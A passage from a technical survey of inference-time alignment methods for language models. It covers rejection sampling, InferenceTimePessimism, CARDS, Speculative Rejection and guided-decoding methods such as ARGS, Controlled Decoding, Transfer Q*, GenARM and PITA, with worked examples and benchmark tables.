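The average number of draws is M/Z, which depends on β and on how often the reference model writes the best answers. The table gives this average for the three replies, and for a variant in which C has a probability of 0.001 and B has 0.499.

| β | Draws when C has probability 0.2 | Draws when C has probability 0.001 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.8 | 2.1 |
| 1 | 2.6 | 4.0 |
| 0.5 | 4.0 | 12.9 |
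| 0.25 | 4.9 | 97 |
| 0.1 | 5.0 | 978 |

Two limits on the average number of draws explain the pattern. The program always accepts an answer with the top reward, so the average can't exceed the average number of draws needed to find one, which is 5 in the first column and 1,000 in the second. It also accepts every answer with probability at least exp(−(r_max − r_min)/β), so the average can't exceed exp((r_max − r_min)/β). For long text, only the second limit is useful, because any particular top answer may be extremely improbable. This limit grows exponentially in 1/β, and with rewards between 0 and 1, it is 22,026 draws at β = 0.1.

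Li and colleagues give the expected number of draws as M, which leaves out Z. In the example, their formula gives 7.4 draws instead of 2.6. It can't be right in general, because adding 10 to every reward at β = 1 multiplies M by 22,026 but doesn't change the tilted distribution or the number of draws.

The program also needs M in advance, which requires knowing the highest reward any answer could get, and reward models don't come with that figure. If the guess for M is too low, the output is wrong, and if it is too high, the output is still correct but the program wastes draws in proportion to the excess.

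### Stopping after a fixed number of draws

In practice, an operator limits the program to N attempts. If it accepts none of them, it returns one more draw from the reference model without testing it. The output therefore follows a mixture of the tilted distribution and the reference model, where the reference model's weight is the probability that all N attempts fail.

The usual measure of the resulting error is total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities two distributions give to any set of answers. In the example, five attempts all fail with probability 0.62⁵, or about 0.09. The reference model is 0.33 away from the tilted distribution, so the output's error is 0.09 × 0.33, or about 0.03. With ten attempts, the error is about 0.003.

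Setting M too low causes another error, which extra draws can't repair. Suppose the operator sets M to 4.5 instead of 7.39. Reply C's acceptance probability should now be 7.39/4.5, but a probability can't exceed 1, so the program still accepts C every time, while it accepts A and B more often than before. The average number of draws falls from 2.6 to 2.0, and C's share of the output falls from 0.53 to 0.41.

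Huang and colleagues adapt a result by Block and Polyanskiy to bound both errors at once. Let K = M/Z, which is the largest factor by which the program can aim to raise an answer's probability. (Block and Polyanskiy call this factor M.) Then

distance ≤ E_K + ½ exp(−N × (1 − E_K)/K)

where E_K is the share of the target that remains out of reach at that factor, the measure that Sriraman and Block used for Best-of-N. At M = 7.39, K is 2.6 and nothing is out of reach. At M = 4.5, K is 1.6 and E_K is 0.21. A larger K shrinks the first term but requires a larger N to keep the second one small.

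Block and Polyanskiy mainly ask how many draws are needed when the largest ratio is unknown or infinite and one knows only some overall divergence between target and reference. If the KL divergence is D, roughly exp(D/ε) draws are enough to get within distance ε, ignoring constants. For D = 1 and ε = 0.1, this is about 22,000 draws. They also prove that in the worst case no other way of selecting among the draws does much better.

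The exponential comes from the logarithm in the KL divergence. Suppose the target gives a total probability of ε to some answers that it makes exp(D/ε) times as likely as the reference model does. These answers add only ε × D/ε = D to the KL divergence, but the program needs about exp(D/ε) draws to reproduce them. The χ² (chi-squared) divergence averages the squared difference between 1 and the ratio of target to reference probability. It grows faster with this ratio, so a χ² divergence of D would rule out such a target. The program would then need only roughly D/ε draws, or about ten for the same numbers.

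### InferenceTimePessimism

Huang and colleagues' InferenceTimePessimism is rejection sampling with a different target. It replaces the KL penalty with a χ² penalty:

maximise over π:  E[r(y)] − β × ½ (C − 1), with C = Σ π(y)²/π_ref(y)

Here C is the coverage coefficient from the previous section, now applied to the program's own policy. C bounds the reward model's average scoring error on the policy's answers, so penalising C limits the harm from a flawed reward model. The KL penalty gives weaker protection because it increases only slightly when the policy gives a small probability to a very unusual answer.

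Setting the derivative of this objective to zero gives the solution:

π(y) = π_ref(y) × max(0, (r(y) − λ)/β)

with λ chosen so that the probabilities add up to one. An answer's weight rises in a straight line with its reward instead of exponentially, and answers that score below λ get no weight at all. For the three replies at β = 1, λ is −0.3, which gives weights of 0.3, 1.3 and 2.3 and probabilities of 0.15, 0.39 and 0.46. At β = 0.5, λ rises to 0.4, so A disappears and B and C get 0.36 and 0.64.

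The algorithm samples from this distribution as follows:

1. Draw N answers and score them.
2. Sort the scores and find the value of λ for which max(0, (r − λ)/β) averages to one over these answers.
3. Draw new answers one at a time and accept each with probability max(0, r − λ)/(R − λ), where R is the highest possible reward.
4. Return the first accepted answer. After N failures, return one more draw untested.

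Rejection sampling needs far fewer draws when the weights rise linearly with reward. With rewards between 0 and 1, no weight can exceed 1/β + 1, so at β = 0.1 the program needs at most about 11 draws per answer in step 3, compared with up to 22,026 for the tilted distribution. The two numbers aren't fully comparable, because β multiplies a different penalty in each case and the same value doesn't steer equally strongly.

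Quality stops degrading with N because β sets the target distribution, whereas in Best-of-N the target depends on N. A larger N now only brings the output closer to the target. In the earlier example, true quality equals score rank except for a worthless top 1%. With β = 0.02, λ is 0.8, the program accepts one draw in ten, and average quality settles at 0.84 however large N becomes, while with Best-of-N it eventually falls almost to zero.

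A badly chosen β still does harm. At β = 0.0002 the program accepts only answers that score above 0.98, three quarters of its output is worthless, and average quality settles at 0.25. The general guarantee has the same structure. Up to constant factors, the regret against a comparison policy with coverage coefficient C is at most

√(C × ε²) + β × C + ε²/β

The second term is the regret from staying too close to the reference model, and the third is the regret from scoring errors. At β = ε/√C all three terms are equal and their total matches the lower bound on regret, which Best-of-N can't do in general. But setting this β requires knowing the reward model's error ε and the coverage C, and operators usually know neither.

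Huang and colleagues call the algorithm "scaling-monotonic", meaning that its guarantee holds for every sufficiently large N. Actual quality can still fall as N grows if it starts out better than the guarantee.

In their experiments, they generated about 20,000 answers to each question and repeatedly drew smaller sets from these. On GSM8K with OASST, a weak reward model, Best-of-N's accuracy rose and then fell as N grew, while InferenceTimePessimism's accuracy rose and stayed up. The next table shows each method's percentage change in accuracy relative to the reference model on GSM8K, for two language models and four reward models, with a budget of 8,192 answers.

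| Reward model | Phi-3-Mini, pessimism | Phi-3-Mini, Best-of-N | Mistral-7B, pessimism | Mistral-7B, Best-of-N |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OASST | +0.9 | −5.6 | +4.2 | −12.1 |
| GEMMA-RM | +5.6 | +4.1 | +25.4 | +22.5 |
| LLAMA-RM | +12.0 | +12.1 | +57.3 | +58.3 |
| ARMO-RM | +12.4 | +13.1 | +53.2 | +63.7 |

Pessimism helps when the reward model is bad. With OASST, it prevents a real loss, though it gains little over doing nothing. With ARMO-RM, it lowers Mistral-7B's score by about ten points. ARMO-RM was the best of the four reward models on the one GSM8K question that Huang and colleagues looked at closely. The answers it scored highest there were all correct, so pessimism could only hurt.

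The comparison also favours pessimism, because Huang and colleagues picked the best β for it but left N at 8,192 for Best-of-N. They report that the two methods perform similarly when N is well tuned. They attribute this to the questions having answers that are simply right or wrong. The ideal policy then raises every correct answer's probability by the same factor, and in this case Best-of-N comes close to the regret floor. They expect a larger difference on tasks with finer grading, such as checking each step of a proof, but haven't tested that. A small trial on open-ended instructions was too noisy to distinguish the methods.

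The main practical reason to use InferenceTimePessimism is that β is easier to get right than N when the reward model is poor, because a good β stays good as computation increases. If N can be tuned on questions with known answers, there seems to be little reason to switch to it.

### Rejecting one segment at a time

All of these methods generate a complete answer before evaluating it, even if the first sentence is already bad. Li and colleagues propose Cascade Reward Sampling (CARDS), which applies the accept-or-reject test to short segments instead.

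To decide where a segment ends, CARDS looks at the entropy of the reference model's next-token probabilities, which is high when the model is unsure what comes next. Models tend to be confident in the middle of a phrase and unsure at the start of a new one. When the entropy passes a threshold, or the segment reaches a length limit such as 32 tokens, the program stops and has the reward model score the answer so far. It keeps the new segment with probability

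min(1, exp((r − τ)/β))

where r is that score and τ is a target score. Otherwise it discards only the latest segment and tries again from the same place. The target rises steadily as the answer gets longer, from slightly above the reward model's score for the bare prompt to the score one wants at the end. At β = 1, a segment that falls one point short still has a 37% chance. As β approaches zero, the rule turns into a plain cut-off.

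Li and colleagues counted model passes and running time on HH-RLHF, a collection of conversations about helpfulness and harmlessness:

| Model and method | Language model passes per answer | Reward model passes per answer | Minutes per 100 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-7B, Best-of-20 | 2,560 | 20 | 235 |
| Llama-7B, whole-answer rejection | 2,554 | 20 | 224 |
| Llama-7B, CARDS | 833 | 39 | 76 |
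| Mistral-7B, Best-of-20 | 2,560 | 20 | 237 |
| Mistral-7B, whole-answer rejection | 1,678 | 15 | 176 |
| Mistral-7B, CARDS | 548 | 27 | 48 |

CARDS calls the reward model about twice as often but generates far fewer tokens, which cuts the time by roughly 70%. The time saving is only about 21% to 24% compared with a method that also abandons bad answers early, by combining Best-of-N with tree search.

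The saving depends on the assumption that a reward model trained on complete answers can also judge incomplete ones that stop at a natural break. In support of this, Li and colleagues found on Llama-7B that scores at their entropy-based breaks identified the preferred answer more accurately than scores at fixed lengths, and correlated better with the final reward. However, even a perfect forecast of the average final reward wouldn't reproduce the tilted distribution, because that requires the soft value of each partial answer, which the next section explains.

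The measured gain in quality also depends on the evaluator. On Mistral-7B, CARDS raised the average reward from 7.2 with whole-answer rejection to 12.5, as scored by the same reward model that had selected the segments. GPT-4's rating of the same two methods rose only from 7.49 to 7.65. This difference is consistent with some over-optimisation of the reward model's score.

Unlike ordinary rejection sampling, CARDS needs a provider that gives access to next-token probabilities and lets the program continue a partial answer. It is also harder to run on many answers in parallel, because their segments end at different times.

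### Dropping the weakest answers midway

Speculative Rejection, introduced in *Fast Best-of-N Decoding via Speculative Rejection* (Sun, Haider and colleagues, 2024), applies early stopping to Best-of-N. The method is motivated by unused memory on the graphics processor (GPU). A GPU that generates many answers at once needs more memory as they get longer, so it must leave room for their full length, and most of its memory is idle at the beginning.

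Their program therefore starts with far more answers than the GPU could finish. When memory is about to run out, it scores all the partial answers with the reward model and drops a fixed fraction, such as half, with the lowest scores. It continues generating the rest until memory runs short again, and finally returns the finished answer with the highest score. If the fraction is zero and the initial batch fits in memory, this is ordinary Best-of-N.

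The method depends on partial scores predicting final ones. Sun and colleagues had Llama-3-8B-Instruct write 1,000 answers to one prompt and scored them after 256 tokens and again at the end. The answer that scored highest at the end had scored 2.92 at the first check. Dropping every answer below 2.92 at that point would have saved about 85% of the tokens and still kept the best answer. Because this cut-off can't be known beforehand, their program drops a fixed fraction of answers instead, and it can lose one that scores low early but high at the end.

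With Llama-3-8B, Best-of-N needed between 16 and 32 GPUs to match the reward that Speculative Rejection reached on one GPU in a similar time. The gain was smaller for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which writes shorter answers and so gives fewer chances to drop any. Part of the advantage may come from software, because Sun and colleagues wrote an efficient program for their method but ran Best-of-N with the standard function of a popular library. They note that this function's speed varies from model to model.

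GPT-4-Turbo also compared each method's answers with those of Best-of-120. Speculative Rejection won 66% of the time on average over three models, and Best-of-3840 won 63%. Speculative Rejection did much better than Best-of-3840 on Llama-3-8B (74% against 59%) but worse on Mistral-7B (69% against 76%).

Speculative Rejection reduces the compute Best-of-N needs for a very large N. Unlike the other methods in this section, it doesn't aim for a distribution that limits drift, and with a very large N, Best-of-N tends to pick answers that a flawed reward model overrates.

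### Learning when to be strict

With an estimate of each partial answer's soft value, rejection sampling can work step by step. The program proposes a next step and accepts it with probability exp(v − B), where v is the estimated soft value divided by β and B is an upper bound on v for every partial answer. If the estimates are right, the finished answers follow the tilted distribution exactly.

Using one limit for all situations wastes many proposals, though. Suppose B is 5, but every possible next step from the current point has a value between 0.2 and 0.6. The program then accepts only about one proposal in a hundred. With a local limit of 0.6, it would accept at least two thirds of them. The accepted steps would have the same distribution, because it depends only on the differences between the values.

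*Learnable Chernoff Baselines for Provable Inference-Time Alignment* (Madhow, Liang and colleagues, 2026) trains a function to predict such a local limit from the current state. The prediction can be too low for some proposals, so the user chooses δ, the share of proposals allowed to exceed the limit. The Chernoff bound, a standard inequality, gives the margin to add to the prediction to stay within δ. A smaller δ raises the limits, which makes the result more accurate but causes more rejections. The function is trained once, and every answer afterwards takes less computation.

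The theory covers language models that write one token at a time, but the main experiments use diffusion models, which start from noise or fully masked text and refine it over many steps. In a two-dimensional toy problem where the rewarded region had a probability of about 0.001, the learned limits matched step-by-step rejection sampling while using only 8% as many proposals. Best-of-N needed about seven times as many proposals as the new method for comparable results.

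The first language test used LLaDA-8B, a diffusion model for text. The prompt asked for a story of three sentences beginning with A, B and C, and the reward was one third for each correct letter. Without steering, the average reward was 0.77. At the strongest setting, exact step-by-step rejection and the learned limits both reached 0.92, but exact rejection used 12.6 times the normal computation and the learned limits used 1.6 times. Best-of-2 reached 0.89 with twice the normal computation. In another test, on sentence completions, the method also beat Best-of-N for the same computation on 102 prompts it hadn't seen in training.

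These savings don't include the work of learning the soft values, and the quality of the result depends on how accurate those estimates are. In the toy problem, both the learned limits and the slower exact procedure missed the tilted distribution because the estimates were inaccurate. Madhow and colleagues came close to that distribution by running their sampler three times and keeping the output with the highest reward.

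## Guided decoding: reweight each next token

Guided decoding aims for the same tilted distribution as rejection sampling, but in a single pass rather than by discarding text. At each step, a second component estimates how good the answer will be if the program picks each candidate token, and the program shifts probability toward the tokens with higher estimates before drawing the next one.

### The soft value and the token rule

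A prefix is an answer that is still unfinished. The estimate that makes guided decoding exact is the prefix's soft value,

V(s) = β log E[exp(r(y)/β)]

where s is the prefix and the average runs over the complete answers y that the reference model could write from there, weighted by their probability. A finished answer has only itself to average over, so its soft value is its reward. The empty prefix has the soft value β log Z, because the average over all answers is the normalising constant Z.

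Write s+z for the prefix s followed by the token z. The token rule multiplies each token's reference probability by exp(soft value/β) of the prefix it leads to, then rescales:

π(z | s) = π_ref(z | s) × exp(V(s+z)/β) / exp(V(s)/β)

These probabilities sum to one because averaging exp(r/β) over all completions of s gives the same result as averaging it over the completions of each s+z and then over the next token. When the rule's probabilities are multiplied along a complete answer, the factor exp(V(s+z)/β) from each step cancels the denominator of the next step, leaving only exp(r(y)/β) from the last step and Z from the first. The answer's probability is therefore π_ref(y) × exp(r(y)/β)/Z, which is the tilted distribution. Bobbili, Dinesha and colleagues (2025) state the same rule in *PITA*.

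The three replies from before, A, B and C, have probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and rewards 0, 1 and 2. If A and B start with the same token and C starts with another, the reference model writes the shared token with probability 0.8, then continues to A with probability 0.625 and to B with 0.375. At β = 1, exp(V) is 0.625 × 1 + 0.375 × 2.72 = 1.64 for the shared token and e² = 7.39 for C's token. Multiplying by the reference probabilities gives 0.8 × 1.64 = 1.32 and 0.2 × 7.39 = 1.48, so C's token gets probability 1.48/2.79 = 0.53, as it should. At the next step, the rule splits the remaining 0.47 into 0.18 for A and 0.29 for B.

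For real text, this average is as intractable to compute as Z, so every practical method uses a substitute for the soft value.

### Average reward and best reward as substitutes

A natural substitute is the average reward of the completions. Mudgal, Lee and colleagues (2023) use it in *Controlled Decoding from Language Models*. In the example, the shared token leads to an average reward of 0.375, so its weight is 0.8 × exp(0.375) = 1.16, and C's token gets a probability of 0.56 instead of 0.53. Reward minus KL divergence falls only slightly, from 1.027 to 1.025.

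The loss can be much larger when β is small and good completions are rare. Suppose two first tokens, A and B, are equally likely. After A, one completion in ten earns a reward of 1 and the rest earn 0, while B always leads to a reward of 0.5. At β = 0.1, the average rewards are 0.1 for A and 0.5 for B, and the program picks B 98% of the time. The soft values are 0.77 and 0.5, and the exact rule picks A 94% of the time. The average reward assumes that the reference model writes the remaining tokens without steering, whereas the exact rule steers those tokens too, so after A it almost always produces the good completion.

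Mudgal and colleagues prove that their rule is optimal, but for an objective that they acknowledge is more restrictive than the one for whole answers. They choose each token to maximise average reward minus a KL penalty on that token alone, assuming that the reference model writes everything afterwards.

*Towards Cost-Effective Reward Guided Text Generation* (2025) goes to the other extreme and scores a prefix by its best possible completion. It trains with the usual Bradley–Terry loss on full answers, plus a constraint that a prefix's score must equal the highest score among its one-token extensions. The soft value lies between the average and the best reward, approaching the average as β grows and the best as β approaches zero. In the example, scoring by the best completion gives the shared token a value of 1, which is B's reward, and C's token then gets only 0.40.

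### Four ways to estimate a prefix's value

The best-known methods get their estimates from different sources. ARGS, by Khanov, Burapacheep and Li (2024), applies an ordinary reward model to the prefix. Controlled Decoding trains a separate network, the prefix scorer. Transfer Q\*, by Chakraborty, Ghosal and colleagues (2024), has an already aligned model finish the answer and scores the result. GenARM, by Xu, Sehwag and colleagues (2024), trains a reward model that scores every token. In the table, k is the number of candidate tokens considered at each step, often 10.

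| Method | Estimate of a prefix's value | What someone must train | Work per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARGS | Reward model's score for the prefix | An ordinary reward model | One language model pass, k reward model passes |
| Controlled Decoding, token by token | Predicted average reward of the reference model's completions | A prefix scorer, from answers with rewards | One language model pass, one prefix scorer call |
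| Transfer Q\* | Reward of a completion by an aligned model | A reward model, and the aligned model if none exists | k completions, k reward model passes |
| GenARM | Token's log-probability under a second network | That network, from preference pairs | One pass through each network |

### Why scores for complete answers mislead on prefixes

ARGS is the simplest of these methods. It takes the k tokens that the language model considers most likely and gives each the score

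log π_ref(z | s) + w × r(s+z)

It then picks the highest-scoring token or samples a token in proportion to the exponentiated scores. When w = 1/β, the sampling version is the token rule with the reward model's score in place of the soft value.

Khanov and colleagues used HH-RLHF and a 7-billion-parameter Llama model to test the version that picks the highest-scoring token. At w = 1.5, the average reward was 19.56% higher than with greedy decoding, which always picks the most likely token, though the same reward model both guided and graded the answers. GPT-4 preferred the steered answer or called a tie on 64.33% of 300 prompts.

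When Khanov and colleagues raised the reward weight w further, the reward model's average score for the finished answers fell, even though every token had been chosen partly for its reward score. They suspect that a large weight favours short-term reward over the coherence of the whole answer. Over-optimisation can't explain the drop, because it would have kept the reward model's own score rising.

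*A Critical Look At Tokenwise Reward-Guided Text Generation* (Rashid, Wu and colleagues, 2024) identifies a more basic problem. The Bradley–Terry loss compares only complete answers, so a reward model can give a prefix any score without changing its loss. In the paper's extreme example, the model gives 0 to every prefix and the correct reward to every complete answer. It fits the training data perfectly, but guiding decoding with it leaves the reference model's probabilities unchanged at every token except the last.

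This theorem rules out a guarantee, and doesn't establish that trained reward models are useless on prefixes. A network may well generalise from complete answers to incomplete ones, and the developers of Cascade Reward Sampling found useful scores at natural breaks in the text. But ARGS needs a score after every token, including in the middle of a phrase. Hu and colleagues compared several estimates by steering every token and having a separate reward model grade the answers, on 100 harmful requests and 100 general instructions. The table gives the change in average score compared with no steering:

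| Estimate | Qwen3-1.7B, harmful requests | Qwen3-1.7B, instructions | Llama-3.2-1B, harmful requests | Llama-3.2-1B, instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARGS | +3.0 | −11.4 | +3.8 | −0.1 |
| Transfer Q\* | +2.0 | −4.8 | +2.8 | −0.8 |
| Network trained on prefixes | +19.5 | +1.3 | +14.8 | +5.5 |

ARGS somewhat improved answers to harmful requests but worsened answers to ordinary instructions, by a wide margin on Qwen. Part of the gap to the last row may come from reward model size, since the trained network learned from an 8-billion-parameter reward model while ARGS and Transfer Q\* used smaller ones from the same series. Xu and colleagues saw a similar failure in their tests, where ARGS often produced gibberish as answers got longer.

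Rashid and colleagues address this by training the reward model on prefixes as well. They cut both answers in a preference pair to the same length and label the preferred answer's prefix as the better one. An individual label may be wrong, since a good answer can begin badly. But with enough data, the difference between two prefixes' scores reflects how likely one is to lead to an answer preferred over the other's. The resulting sampler, PARGS, still doesn't produce the tilted distribution, because these scores aren't soft values either.

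On Reddit summaries with GPT2-large, PARGS averaged 2.36 on a separate reward model, compared with 1.57 for ARGS and 2.2 for Best-of-10. With the larger Zephyr-7B on UltraFeedback, a set of general instructions, the averages were 0.21 for PARGS, 0.01 for ARGS and 1.15 for Best-of-10. Training on prefixes clearly helps, but on the second task PARGS fell far short of Best-of-10, the simplest method. However, PARGS can need much less computation. In a dialogue test where the reward model was about one-twentieth the size of the language model, PARGS added 47% to the computation for each token, while Best-of-10 adds 900%.

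### Controlled Decoding: token by token or block by block

Mudgal and colleagues train their prefix scorer in two ways. In CD-FUDGE, which adapts an earlier method called FUDGE, the reference model writes complete answers and the reward model scores them. The network then learns to predict the final reward from every prefix of each answer. Different answers that share a prefix end with different rewards, and the prediction with the smallest squared error is their average. (Training the network to predict exp(r/β) instead would yield the soft value, but for small β a few answers would dominate that average and make it hard to learn.)

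CD-Q doesn't need answers from the reference model. At each prefix, its training target is the average of the network's own predictions for all possible next tokens, weighted by the reference model's probabilities. The target is the actual reward only at the end of an answer. Training thus spreads information about rewards backwards from complete answers to their beginnings.

Once trained, the scorer can guide every token or select among longer blocks. The blockwise version applies Best-of-K to one block at a time: it draws K continuations of M tokens each from the reference model, keeps the one with the highest score, and repeats. The usual upper bound on its KL divergence is log K − (K−1)/K per block, so three blocks with K = 6 have a bound of about 2.9, the same as Best-of-50.

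A test with answer length as the reward shows how much this can save. Length can be measured exactly, so there is no flawed reward model to exploit. On Reddit conversations with PaLM 2-XXS, a small Google model, blockwise CD-Q with K = 6 reached about the same length and KL divergence as Best-of-50. It can also show the user each block as soon as it is chosen, while Best-of-N must finish all its answers first.

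The results for helpfulness and harmlessness were less impressive. With a larger PaLM 2 model as judge, steering token by token improved little over the unsteered model. Blockwise steering improved a lot but didn't match ordinary Best-of-N at the same KL divergence. Even when given both full answers, the prefix scorers identified the preferred one in only about 63% of test pairs, compared with 71% for the reward model used to train them. Larger blocks gave better results, up to the longest tested, 32 tokens. One plausible reason is that tokenwise steering applies a noisy score a hundred times or more, while blockwise steering applies it only a few times, to pieces of text that differ more.

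Rashid and colleagues count it as a drawback that the scorer needs retraining whenever the language model changes, because it learns the value of one particular model's completions. Mudgal and colleagues tried their scorer on two larger PaLM 2 models without retraining and found it on par with Best-of-N. These models belonged to the same family, so the experiment gives little evidence about whether a scorer transfers to a model that writes very differently.

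### Transfer Q\*: let an aligned model finish the answer

Chakraborty and colleagues object to Controlled Decoding because it judges a prefix by what an unaligned model would do next. Many models already tuned on human preferences are freely available, and Transfer Q\* uses one of them to look ahead. For each of ten candidate tokens, the aligned model writes the remainder of the answer, and the reward model scores the complete text. The program then chooses the next token with probability proportional to

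π_aligned(z | s) × exp(estimate/α)

where α sets the strength of steering. This avoids scoring unfinished text, but it needs ten completions for every token. A 128-token answer requires more than 80,000 generated tokens if each completion runs to the full length.

The formula starts from the aligned model's probabilities and tilts them again. In the example, if the aligned model follows the tilted distribution exactly and α = 1, C's token gets probability 0.82 instead of 0.53. Chakraborty and colleagues bound the drift from the original model, but their bound grows in proportion to the length of the answer. With α = 1, rewards between 0 and 1, and 128 tokens, the bound is above 128, too loose to be of much use.

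An aligned model may have learned from a different reward than the one the operator wants. Chakraborty and colleagues correct for this by multiplying each completion's reward by how much more likely the completion would be under a model aligned to the desired reward than under the existing one. If the two rewards differ a lot, a few completions get very large weights, and the algorithm as written draws only one completion per candidate token. In their tests with deliberately altered reward models, the correction still gave higher rewards than using the aligned model without it.

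On three pairs of models and datasets, with GPT-4 as the judge, Transfer Q\* beat or tied the aligned model alone on 70% to 77% of 300 prompts, and beat or tied Controlled Decoding on 65% to 67%. The second comparison used an approximate version of Controlled Decoding without a trained prefix scorer. Chakraborty and colleagues treat Best-of-N as the ideal and present Transfer Q\* as narrowing the gap to it. Since Transfer Q\* generates ten completions per token and Best-of-10 generates ten in total, it is hard to see when the extra computation would be worthwhile.

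### GenARM: a reward for every token

GenARM avoids look-ahead by building the reward from token scores. Xu and colleagues take a second language model, with next-token probabilities π_r, and define an answer's reward as its log-probability under that model:

r(x, y) = log π_r(y₁ | x) + log π_r(y₂ | x, y₁) + … + log π_r(y_T | x, y₁ … y_T₋₁)

They train it on ordinary preference pairs with the Bradley–Terry loss, so that the preferred answer gets the higher total. To generate text, the program multiplies the two models' probabilities at each step and rescales:

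π(z | s) ∝ π_ref(z | s) × π_r(z | s)^(1/β)

Generating each token takes one pass through each network, and the second network scores the entire vocabulary at once. Both networks must use the same vocabulary.

Xu and colleagues prove that defining rewards as log-probabilities excludes nothing important. The definition requires the exponentials of all possible answers' rewards to add up to one. Any reward function meets this requirement after subtracting a suitable constant for each prompt, which doesn't change the tilted distribution.

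However, the proof concerns whole answers, and the sampler rescales at every token, which gives a different result. In the example, rewards of 0, 1 and 2 correspond to probabilities π_r of 0.09, 0.24 and 0.67. The shared first token gets 0.09 + 0.24 = 0.33 and C's token gets 0.67. Multiplying by the reference probabilities gives 0.8 × 0.33 = 0.27 and 0.2 × 0.67 = 0.13, so C's token has probability 0.33 after normalizing. The exact value is 0.53, so the sampler is wrong even though π_r reproduces every reward perfectly. The shared token is weighted up twice for leading to two answers, once in the reference probability and once in π_r. A different π_r would give the exact tilted distribution, but the training loss isn't designed to find it.

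Whatever its target, GenARM did well in practice. Xu and colleagues tested several methods on HH-RLHF with a 7-billion-parameter Llama model and 300 prompts. They used GPT-4 to compare each method's responses with those of the same model fine-tuned with direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on preference pairs without a separate reward model.

| Method | Win rate against DPO, ties counting half | Seconds for 128 tokens |
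|---|---|---|
| ARGS | 26.9% | 7.7 |
| Transfer Q\* | 33.7% | 130.5 |
| Cascade Reward Sampling | 41.9% | 87.1 |
| GenARM | 51.4% | 7.3 |

The difference between GenARM and DPO is within sampling error, which is about three percentage points with 300 prompts. Transfer Q\* was at a disadvantage because Xu and colleagues limited its completions to 20 tokens to save time, so the reward model again scored unfinished answers.

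GenARM is most attractive when the language model is too large to train. Xu and colleagues used a 7-billion-parameter reward model to guide a 70-billion-parameter Tulu 2 model on the 805 prompts of AlpacaEval 2, a test of general instructions. The guided model closed more than 70% of the gap in win rate between the untuned model and one fine-tuned with DPO. It also beat Best-of-16 with an ordinary reward model of the same size, using much less computation.

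Operators can also combine several reward networks, such as one for helpfulness and one for harmlessness, by giving each its own exponent in the formula. They can then change the balance without retraining, but each additional goal requires another network. *PARM* (2025) instead mixes sets of parameters inside one reward network according to the user's priorities, and *UniARM* (2026) develops this approach further.

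### Steering only where the model is unsure

The program should apply the rule at every token if the soft values are exact. When they are noisy estimates, each intervention can also do damage. Sparse Inference-time Alignment (SIA), a method from Hu and colleagues, therefore applies the rule only when the entropy of the reference model's next-token probabilities is above a threshold.

Guided decoding can skip tokens the reference model is confident about, because steering would leave most of them unchanged and evaluating the alternatives would waste computation. If the reference model gives one token a probability of 0.99, an alternative at 0.01 needs a soft value 4.6β higher to become equally likely.

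Hu and colleagues tested other ways to choose which tokens to steer, including random tokens, the first tokens of the answer, and tokens where the model's attention reaches far back in the text. Steering at high-entropy tokens worked best overall. Steering the first tokens was competitive for harmful requests when only a small share of tokens could be steered, but it did worse on general instructions. The best entropy threshold was about the same for all models and tasks. Harmful requests made the models less certain, so the same threshold led to more steering.

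Hu and colleagues also changed how the prefix network is trained. The usual loss, as in CD-FUDGE, trains the network to predict an answer's final reward from every prefix of that answer. When the training data contain only one or two answers per prompt, the network tends to give nearly the same value to all of an answer's prefixes. Hu and colleagues require only that the average of the predictions along an answer match its reward. On Qwen3-1.7B with every token steered, this raised the score by a further 2.4 points on general instructions and 3.3 points on harmful requests.

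The new loss has a weakness similar to the one Rashid and colleagues found in ordinary reward models. For an answer with four prefixes and a reward of 2, predictions of 2, 2, 2 and 2 fit as well as 0, 0, 0 and 8. The loss doesn't force the individual values to be correct, so the method relies on the network to generalise sensibly across answers. Hu and colleagues offer some evidence that it does, since the network gave lower values to passages they deliberately made worse.

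Nearly all models did best with 20% to 80% of tokens steered. Steering about 20% usually matched Best-of-8 with roughly a quarter of the computation. Qwen3 models without instruction training equalled or beat the official instruction-trained versions on most of the tests when 20% to 40% of tokens were steered. Llama 3 models did so only on safety and remained behind on helpfulness and honesty, which Hu and colleagues attribute to the base models' poor fluency.

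The reward model that graded these tests came from the same series as the one that supplied the training scores, so it may share some of that model's errors. Hu and colleagues repeated a few comparisons with GPT-4o as the judge and saw the same trends. They acknowledge that some tokens the model predicts with high confidence have large effects on what follows. For example, if a model begins a harmful answer with high confidence, the method would not steer it at that point.

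### PITA: learning guidance directly from preferences

PITA, a method by Bobbili and colleagues, trains without a reward model. Given a prefix, the reference model writes one completion greedily and samples several others. A judge decides whether each sampled completion is better than the greedy one. A small network then learns to predict the probability P that a completion sampled from a given prefix beats the greedy one.

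To turn these probabilities into guidance, Bobbili and colleagues assume the Bradley–Terry model. Under that assumption, log[P/(1 − P)] is the difference between a completion's reward and the greedy completion's reward, which gives

V(s+z) = constant + β log E[(P/(1 − P))^(1/β)]

with the average running over the reference model's completions of s+z. The constant is the greedy completion's reward. It is the same for every next token, so it drops out of the token rule.

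In practice, PITA only approximates this average. Its network predicts the average of P, and the program treats every completion as if it had that chance of winning. Suppose two completions are equally likely to be generated, and one wins half the time while the other wins 90% of the time. At β = 1, the formula needs the average of the odds 1 and 9, which is 5, but the average P of 0.7 corresponds to odds of only 2.3. Like the average reward, this shortcut undervalues prefixes that lead to a mixture of ordinary and excellent answers.

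Bobbili and colleagues tested PITA on GSM8K with an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. They compared it with Q#, an earlier method that learns the distribution of rewards after each prefix and computes the soft value from it. One version of Q# used labels marking which answers were correct, and another used a reward model learned from preferences.

| Method | Correct, one answer | Correct, majority of eight | KL divergence |
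|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 69.1% | 85.8% | – |
| Q#, true rewards | 78.4% | 88.1% | 2.65 |
| Q#, learned reward model | 67.2% | 78.1% | 2.48 |
| PITA | 77.1% | 86.2% | 6.15 |

PITA came close to the version with true rewards on single answers, while the version with a learned reward model did worse than no steering. But PITA drifted more than twice as far from the reference model, so the comparison doesn't show which method gains more for the same drift. When the final answer was chosen by a vote over eight answers, PITA's advantage over the reference model nearly disappeared.

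A second test used puzzles in which a GPT-2 model had to find the right path through a small graph. The model solved between 20% and 50% of them without steering, and at least 97% with PITA, Q# or Controlled Decoding. Controlled Decoding, which uses the average reward, slightly outperformed Q#, which uses the soft value. At least on tasks this simple, how accurately the network learns the average reward or soft value seems to matter more than which of the two it learns.

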